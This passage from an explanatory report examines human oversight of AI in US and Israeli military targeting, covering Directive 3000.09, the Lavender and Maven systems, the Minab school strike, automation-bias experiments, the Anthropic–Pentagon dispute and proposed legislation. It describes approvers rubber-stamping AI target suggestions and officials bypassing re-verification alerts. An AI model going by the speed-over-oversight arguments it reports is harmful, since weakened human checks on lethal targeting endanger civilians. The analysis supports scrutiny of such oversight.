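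CSIS has argued that targeting software should count as part of the weapon. Even then, the senior review would probably not apply, because an officer who approves a suggestion has arguably selected the target, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

The software is also becoming more directly connected to the weapon. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, representatives of Palantir, an American data company, said in May 2026 that its military platform can make all the connections between the sensor and the weapon once an operator approves a target. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. Such software would be harder to describe as separate from the weapon, though a person would still approve each target.

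A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This misreading dates from 2012, and the official was repeating it to reassure people about software that the directive may not cover.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants to be killed. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing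 a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

Common Dreams quotes another source, B., who said a person had to verify each target "for just a few seconds" and contrasted this with checks that officers made at first.

According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 reported a 10 percent error rate for Lavender. The mistakes included men who had the same name as a Hamas member and people who had inherited a militant's phone number. Checking that the target was male would not catch a man misidentified because of his name. If the list had 37,000 people, which is one of the disputed figures, that rate would mean 3,700 mistakes. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

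The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but rejected this account of it. In a reply quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the military called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and dismissed +972's figures as "baseless in fact".

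The accounts of Lavender come from six unnamed intelligence officers. The Guardian published a similar report, but The Conversation notes that it used the same sources, so it does not independently confirm the accounts. The Israeli reply does not settle the matter either, because people can accept nearly everything a tool recommends even if it was designed only to advise them. The Cove points out that even if the Israeli procedure was adequate, the military has not documented it well enough to withstand an independent review.

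If the officers' accounts are accurate, the sweeping approval, however reckless, was a revision of the rules because someone with authority gave it. The decline in checking that B. described looks more like drift, unless someone ordered that too.

### Maven in the Iran war

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also worked out which unit was best placed to attack a target, from what direction and with which munitions.

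Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Maven can suggest targets and help people rank them, and that it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. Maven also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarize documents.

Maven's suggestions need checking. Air Force Times cites a 2024 report in which Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. If that rate held in combat, reviewers would have to catch about four mistakes in every ten identifications. But the software may have improved by 2026, and the figure is weak evidence about fixed sites that analysts had identified years earlier.

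The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 342 a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes this scale and pace as the new element, since armed forces had been using AI in targeting for years.

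### How long each approval could take

If people review targets around the clock, the average time available is:

minutes per target = approvers × 1,440 ÷ targets a day

A day has 1,440 minutes. The table applies the formula to the first day of the war and to the 38-day average. The numbers of approvers are hypothetical because the Pentagon has not published the actual number.

| | 1 approver | 10 approvers | 50 approvers |
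|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 86 seconds | 14.4 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 342 targets a day | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |

"Approvers" here means people on duty at the same time. If ten people split the day into two twelve-hour shifts, only five are working at once, and they have 7.2 minutes for each target on the first day. At 20 seconds per target, the time +972's source described, a single approver position staffed around the clock could approve 4,320 targets in a day.

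The formula shows how quickly the time available for each target falls when the number of targets grows and the staff does not. It does not measure how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target. An approver might need ten seconds for a runway and an hour for a building in a crowded street. Some of the first day's targets may also have been Israel's, with Israeli officers approving them.

Vetting before the day of an attack matters most. Former military officials told Albergotti that the military base next to the school in Minab was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers could scrutinize. Reviewers would normally have looked at the base again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If so, the approval on the day was the last of several checks, and 86 seconds might be enough to confirm that nothing had changed, provided the earlier checks were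 sound and the approver could see any new information.

A target that the software finds during the fighting has no such history. The review on the day may be its only one, in which case the formula comes much closer to measuring all the human judgment the target receives. In a hypothetical scenario in The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target recommended by an ally's model, and the legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The commander has never met the analysts who prepared the case.

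### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force, less than 100 yards from the compound's naval base. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

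Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, relays Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's inquiry, which cites officials familiar with the inquiry. According to that account, some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, including a playground, but the information never reached the main American targeting database, which still listed the school as part of the base. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, describes the same failure, saying that others missed an analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected.

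The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's software for preparing targets displayed such alerts, and the sources said the officials bypassed them for "expediency".

Press reports also blame a shortage of people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. NPR reported, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that Defense Secretary Hegseth had dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office Congress created to protect civilians. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists the reduced staff as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and reliance on Maven. Its headline is therefore much more definite about AI than its summary of the findings.

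How much the software contributed is still disputed. Albergotti blamed human analysts in March, arguing that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images or searching the internet. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that outdated data and a fast process mattered more than any chatbot. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, by the legal scholar Crootof (2026), groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

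These arguments are persuasive about where the error began, since the record was wrong long before the war, but less so about why nobody caught it. According to Bloomberg's sources, the inquiry also found that compressed schedules and heavy reliance on AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing military practice.

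Human approval would have been a poor safeguard at Minab if the approvers relied on the same outdated record as the software. More time would have helped only if they had used it to check a recent image or find the analyst's note.

If CNN's sources are right, practice also departed from a stated safeguard in the Minab case. The alerts were still in the software, and someone looking only at the procedure would have thought that officers verified old intelligence before a strike. It is not clear whether officials had been bypassing the alerts for years, which would be drift, or did so only in the rush to war, which might have been a single bad decision.

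### What Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon have said

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Louis Mosley, who runs the company's business in Britain and Europe, had earlier told the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision" and that responsibility must stay with the military. MyJoyOnline, which carried the interview, also mentions analysts' concern that Maven leaves little time for "meaningful verification", which could be valid even if a human always makes the final decision.

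Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms when the war began. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A source close to the company told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude had not drawn up lists of targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if Claude only summarized documents about a target and did not suggest it, an approver who reads only the summary may still depend on Claude.

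It may be hard to establish after a strike what the software did. Asked about a death in American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If record-keeping was no better in 2026, investigators may have to rely on what the approvers remember.

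The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. Two officials told The Intercept (2026) that by 11 March it had preliminarily found that the United States hit the school by mistake, using outdated coordinates from another defense agency. The military then opened a formal investigation, whose findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted in Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. But in July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed CNN's report that the Pentagon had put off a review of the intelligence itself.

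Lawmakers demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not done so by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own agency to another or to the software.

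### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call errors of omission and commission. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because a machine has not alerted them, such as missing a school because no warning appeared on the screen. They make an error of commission when they follow a machine's bad advice, such as approving a wrong target it suggested.

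In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to such advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

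People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was highest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on a targeting system might therefore make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. However, the participants were members of the public, and their answers didn't put any lives at risk.

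Holbrook and colleagues made the decision feel more serious in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its mark, and had to remember which kind it was and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decisions. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

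This experiment measured each person's answer before and after the advice, so it shows that the advice made decisions worse. But the task was mainly a test of memory, and participants could not look for more evidence. The task resembles a rushed approval much more than a review by an analyst with access to the original images.

Professional training may not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave six written medical cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half the doctors could consult correct suggestions from ChatGPT. The others received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Doctors given correct suggestions averaged 84.9 percent, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3 percent. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether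 they would have done better alone.

None of these experiments involved officers approving real strikes, and their error rates do not transfer to Gaza or Iran. But their results make it unsafe to assume that a person who is free to reject suggestions will reject the bad ones. People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's excessive trust in Patriot with the Navy's tendency to favour people over the machine on Aegis ships, which can also cause harm. If Albergotti is right that an automated comparison of images could have revealed the school, a reviewer who ignored such a warning would be making this second mistake.

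Automation bias can also occur without haste. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 of the postmasters who ran its branches because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Its managers had far longer than 14 minutes per case and substantial evidence that the system was wrong, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters had stolen money.

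## The 2026 order to rewrite US policy

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to still be in force. Other rules on military AI changed faster. That year the Pentagon told AI suppliers to drop their own limits on military use, cut off one that refused, and reportedly revised its doctrine on choosing targets. A Senate committee also approved a bill that would turn much of the directive into law.

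### "Any lawful use"

In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth set out the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy in a six-page memo. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may do something its users did not intend. One of his seven showcase projects was to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth mentioned neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, though the memo's classified annex may cover them.

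He gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this clause gives up any say in how much of a decision must be left to a person, as long as the use is legal. The remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, and the Pentagon can change its policies without asking Congress.

Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. The senior review of autonomous weapons is not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 reserves waivers of that review for the Deputy Secretary, so the board probably should not waive it. But Hegseth did not exempt the directive, and an official in a hurry might think the board's newer and broader power was enough to waive the review. Congress must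 be notified of waivers issued under the department's guidance on autonomy in weapon systems, but the board's power comes from a different document, so it is unclear whether Congress would be told of such a waiver.

The memo's timetable for new software may more directly affect the people who approve targets. Hegseth wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Officers learn what mistakes a system tends to make by working with it, and a new model may make different ones. He ordered measurements of how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission, but not of how often people catch its mistakes.

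### Two limits that Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

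In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protected Americans less than it seemed to. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

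The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not have authority over its decisions. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would ever have "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit.

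The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations apart from its usage limits. Calling the company was a way to relax those limits, though a commander who had to call a supplier in the middle of an attack would have good reason to object.

The two sides may have been closer on the use of weapons than this suggests. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. They disagreed about who would be able to change that later. Officials could drop an intention at any time, but a contractual limit would have forced them to renegotiate or find another supplier. Anthropic valued the limit because it would constrain officials in this way, which is also why the Pentagon objected to it.

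The wording would probably have caused trouble even if the two sides had agreed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes the disputed use as "fully autonomous weapons", while the contract referred to "lethal autonomous warfare". Directive 3000.09 uses neither phrase. Its category of autonomous weapons includes a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and neither phrase makes it obvious whether Anthropic's limit would have kept Claude out of such a battery.

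### The ban and the court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The United States attacked Iran the next day, while the military was still using Claude.

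Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a military system, but the government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. Lin also cited an email in which Michael told Amodei, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, that "we are very close here" on a contract. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

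The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law. Two of the three judges found on 25 September that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This left one designation unlawful and the other in force, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, warning that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

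The rulings affected Anthropic's business more than the military's use of Claude. As Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported, the Pentagon already planned to finish removing the company's products by 30 September, and Lin's ruling did not stop the removal. Neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

The limit on autonomous warfare therefore disappeared along with the supplier that had insisted on it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down. A company that refuses to let the military use its model in a certain way cannot stop a competitor from agreeing to that use. The change was clearly a revision rather than drift, since Hegseth had the authority to set contract terms,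 did so in writing and gave his reasons.

### What Trump ordered in June

The White House memorandum, NSPM-11, has one sentence on Directive 3000.09. The update and the yearly reviews are supposed to account for AI's fast-growing abilities, ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and keep the directive consistent with the memorandum's general policy. Trump did not specify how much human judgment the new version should require or whether it should keep the senior review.

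Under the general policy, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers" to AI, but they must also test it rigorously and make sure it is reliable and controllable. Commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. Trump also criticized America's competitors for using military AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", which suggests he did not want the United States to look the same.

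Much could depend on how the drafters use the word "controllability". The memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". A missile battery with a human on the loop would meet this definition. A drone that nobody could stop in flight might also meet it, if its owners studied the results afterwards and corrected the software before the next mission. Adding the definition to "appropriate levels of human judgment" would do no harm, but replacing that phrase with it, which nothing in the memorandum tells the drafters to do, would make the standard much weaker.

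The order had so little content that outside groups judged it largely by its tone. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, welcomed the memorandum as a step towards modern institutions.

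Ninety days was a short time for this work. In 2022, Michael Horowitz received the job of updating the directive, and the department issued the new version in January 2023. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, but had received no answer when NOTUS interviewed him.

The department may be late. It may also have finished a text without publishing it, or put some of the new policy in the classified annex that Trump ordered by the same date. If Hegseth has changed the directive, the law requires him to brief the defence committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress should know even if the public does not.

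A late update that other offices have debated would be better than one issued on time that nobody could challenge. But the silence makes planning harder for developers, who have to decide now whether to design a weapon around a review that may soon change.

### What a new text could settle

An update could fill gaps in the 2023 version without loosening it. Just Security argues for a limited revision of the definitions. One of its examples is "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for systems that plan, test and carry out a series of actions by themselves. The directive classifies each weapon by what it does after someone activates it. But an AI agent might choose a target, pick a drone and write its instructions, while the drone only flies to a location. A reviewer who looked only at the drone would find little autonomy.

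If the directive counted targeting software as part of the weapon, as CSIS proposes, it would cover the agent too. It could also cover a lot of ordinary intelligence software, unless the drafters carefully defined which software counts as part of the weapon.

The rewrite could also address drones that lose contact with their operators. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final targets, but according to Just Security, the drones could adjust their path after losing the signal, use their cameras to identify and rank targets, and detonate on their own. Restoring the 2012 rule on lost communications would make the directive both clearer and stricter.

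Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about what the Pentagon might change, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable when a failure would make a weapon useless to the military. It is less reassuring in a case like Patriot, which the Army considered a success while known faults in identifying aircraft went uncorrected.

### The reported change in targeting doctrine

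Targeting doctrine may affect practice sooner than the directive does, because it guides the officers who use targeting software every day. In June Bloomberg reported on internal Pentagon documents that revised this doctrine. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's report, says the Pentagon expects AI to play a more important role in choosing targets.

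According to Life.ru's Russian headline, the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI, which goes further than the site's summary of Bloomberg. A more important role for AI could mean that, but it could also mean that software sorts more of the intelligence before people choose targets. Life.ru receives money from a Russian government ministry, which is a reason to rely on its summary rather than its headline.

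If the doctrine now expects officers to start from an AI system's suggestions, officers who once built a case for each target would mostly review cases that software had built. That change could matter a great deal even if a person still approves every target. Senior officers may have debated it thoroughly before approving it, but while the text is internal, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected or what evidence the drafters considered.

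### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence policy act on 10 June, five days after Trump's order. Its rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the draft's basic text. The table compares the main provisions with the existing rules.

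| Subject | Existing position | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" under Pentagon policy | The same standard in law |
| Senior review | Pentagon policy | Required by law |
| Intervention | Operators can stop supervised weapons; people can deactivate AI that misbehaves | Systems must allow supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control if something fails |
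| Target selection | Relevant staff can audit the technology | Systems keep records of the data and logic behind each selection |
| Failures | Monitoring after fielding | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | A 2022 policy promise to keep a human in the loop | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one |

The draft's provisions on intervention seem stricter than the directive, which lets senior reviewers approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. But a system can "allow" supervision while nobody is watching it. The draft would guarantee that a stop button exists, which is worth having, but not that anyone has the time or information to use it.

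The target records could be the most useful part, because the military has been able to determine so little after a strike about the software's role in it. If the military recorded the data behind each selection, investigators of a strike like the one on the school in Minab could check whether the software used an outdated entry and whether a warning was available.

That assumes the rule covers software that only recommends targets. The draft appears to cover such software in one respect. NOTUS reports that it would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which goes beyond the directive's focus on weapons. But NOTUS adds that the draft does not describe what this judgment would look like, so an officer who approved targets in 20 seconds each could still claim to comply.

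The main weakness of putting the standard into law is that Congress would make the phrase hard to remove but leave its meaning to the Pentagon, which has called it flexible for years. The provisions on records and manual control are firmer, because an inspector can check whether a weapon meets them.

The nuclear ban is narrow too. It covers the decision to launch or detonate a weapon but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

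The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version late on 4 June. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes politically charged debates, including one on the Iran war. The vote came the day before Trump issued NSPM-11 and four days before Reed and Coons introduced their bill, so the committee's text was not a response to either. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* shows that the bill, H.R. 8800, went to the House floor with a list of amendments. It is unclear whether the House wants similar rules on autonomous weapons.

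The act does not appear to have become law by early December. POGO, a watchdog group, has called it "almost done", and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to it by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber supports, so the Senate committee's vote is evidence of some agreement between the parties but not yet a commitment.

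### Less money for testing

The Senate draft would give DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, the additional duty of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

Much of what the public knows about the unfinished repairs to Patriot comes from DOT&E. The services have their own testers, so cuts to DOT&E might remove some duplication. But an office outside the services has more freedom to publish unwelcome results, even though publishing them did not get the Patriot training fixed.

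The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft on 15 November, so the size of the cut was not final and Congress can restore the money. If the cut takes effect and the new duties become law, the Pentagon could formally meet the testing requirement with fewer, shorter or less realistic tests.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

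On 30 September Hegseth announced a headquarters that would unite the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to connect soldiers with engineers and entrepreneurs so that they can change equipment quickly as they learn from using it. Decisions and money would move closer to front-line units. Each service would set up its own part of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

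The idea has support in Congress, where the Senate committee had proposed a similar command for robotics in June. An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set tight deadlines of 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's powers and 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead it.

Along with the command, Hegseth announced new career fields for people who work with autonomous systems, saying that the military needed "institutional knowledge and career paths". These could improve human oversight by preventing the kind of turnover that kept Patriot crews from becoming expert. A soldier who has worked with drones for ten years is much more likely to notice when one is behaving strangely.

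Fast changes make it harder to follow the directive's rule on repeat reviews of modified weapons. If engineers update a drone every week, someone has to keep track of how the changes add up. A front-line unit under attack would struggle to do this, and a headquarters that has promised to deliver quickly may not want to. The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and keeping them effective. That description does not cover who checks that their operators can still exercise judgment.

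### Whether to revise the rule every year

Supporters of a yearly review can point to how slowly the directive has changed. Officials worked for ten years with an unclear definition of a "specific target group", and some wrongly thought the policy contained a ban. A yearly review would have given the department several chances to correct both problems. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a new AI policy can be outdated within six months.

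Rounds's point supports frequent changes to technical rules, such as how to test a weapon whose software learns from new data. It is a weaker reason to change the main standard. Horowitz said the current version was meant to adapt to new technology. A rule that requires enough human judgment for the circumstances still applies when faster drones change those circumstances.

Yearly revision is dangerous because each version becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose the directive required operators to be able to stop a weapon within 10 seconds, and each review allowed 20 percent more time. No single change would look alarming, but after five reviews the limit would be almost 25 seconds. Someone with authority would have approved every step, as NASA's managers did when they accepted more and more damage to the shuttle's seals. Frequent revisions also give outsiders more texts to compare,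 and a deleted rule can easily escape notice, as one did in the 2023 version.

Yet a standard as flexible as "appropriate" can loosen without any revision. If the Pentagon openly revised the directive, critics would at least have a new text to object to. Trump also ordered an annual review, not a rewrite, so the department could examine the directive and leave it unchanged.

The outcome will probably depend on the evidence the reviewers examine. Trump told them to consider AI's growing abilities and a policy of faster adoption. He did not ask them to count how many weapons had avoided senior review, or to study near misses and how much time operators actually had. With those instructions, reviewers will hear mostly from people whom the rules are slowing down. The Senate's incident repository would give them evidence on the other side. The 2023 directive's rule for modified weapons, which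 compares a weapon with the version reviewers originally approved, is also a useful model. The department could likewise compare each new version of its policy with the 2023 text and explain every protection that has become weaker.

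## What has made some commitments last

The main standard in Directive 3000.09 has kept the same wording since 2012, while the Army's advice against Patriot's automatic mode did not last through the 1991 Gulf War. Unchanged wording is weak evidence that a commitment has lasted, because people can keep the text while doing less and less to honour it. It is stronger evidence if they still follow the commitment when it gets in their way. Few commitments to human oversight have clearly held up under those conditions, and some of the most respected have hardly been tested.

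### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The Army and the Navy have run very similar automation for decades, so differences in how they use it probably come partly from the organizations themselves. Kahn and colleagues match the settings of the two services' systems. In both, the crew can identify radar tracks by hand or let the computer do it. Both systems can also pick out threats and leave the firing to the crew, or fire by themselves unless somebody stops them. On Aegis ships, this last setting is called Auto-Special.

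The Army came out of the Gulf War treating automatic fire as normal. In 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, reversing what it had told units in 1984. The Army explained that crews have very little time to decide once the system classifies a target as a ballistic missile. That is true, but it does not answer the original objection, which concerned aircraft. Because the written rule now matched the practice, an inspector comparing the two in 2002 would have found nothing wrong.

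The Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for querying transponders might be faulty and advised sailors to send as many aircraft as possible to any contact that did not answer. Meanwhile, Army trainers were teaching Patriot crews to trust the system.

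This suggests that a commitment is more likely to last when an organization builds it into people's jobs. A commander in a hurry can more easily ignore a sentence in a manual than several sailors whose job is to identify aircraft. The Navy already pays those sailors in peacetime, so involving them in a fight costs little extra.

The evidence is thinner for the Navy than for the Army. The manual appeared three years after USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. It also told sailors that if time was short and the right reply did not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy," a presumption very similar to the one that had counted against the airliner.

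Keeping people in charge did not prevent that shootdown, or the one in 2024, when another Aegis cruiser shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea after rushed training. The Navy's preference for human decisions may have lasted, but its value depends on training, which can get worse even if the preference remains.

Some of the success that Kahn and colleagues attribute to organization is probably due to design. Aegis crews can automate one piece of identification, such as querying every aircraft in a certain area, and leave the rest to people. Patriot's automatic mode offered few such choices. A warship also has room for a much larger team than the van from which two people ran a Patriot battery.

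### Human decision over nuclear weapons

The clearest US promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the President's decisions on using them. That wording is broad enough to include the warnings and analysis the President receives before deciding. But a posture review sets out one administration's policy, which the next administration can replace.

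Two years later China joined a narrower version. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two leaders agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement made it more embarrassing for either government to say the opposite, but it gave neither a way to check what the other was doing.

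Congress included a similar idea in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 sets out a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorization.

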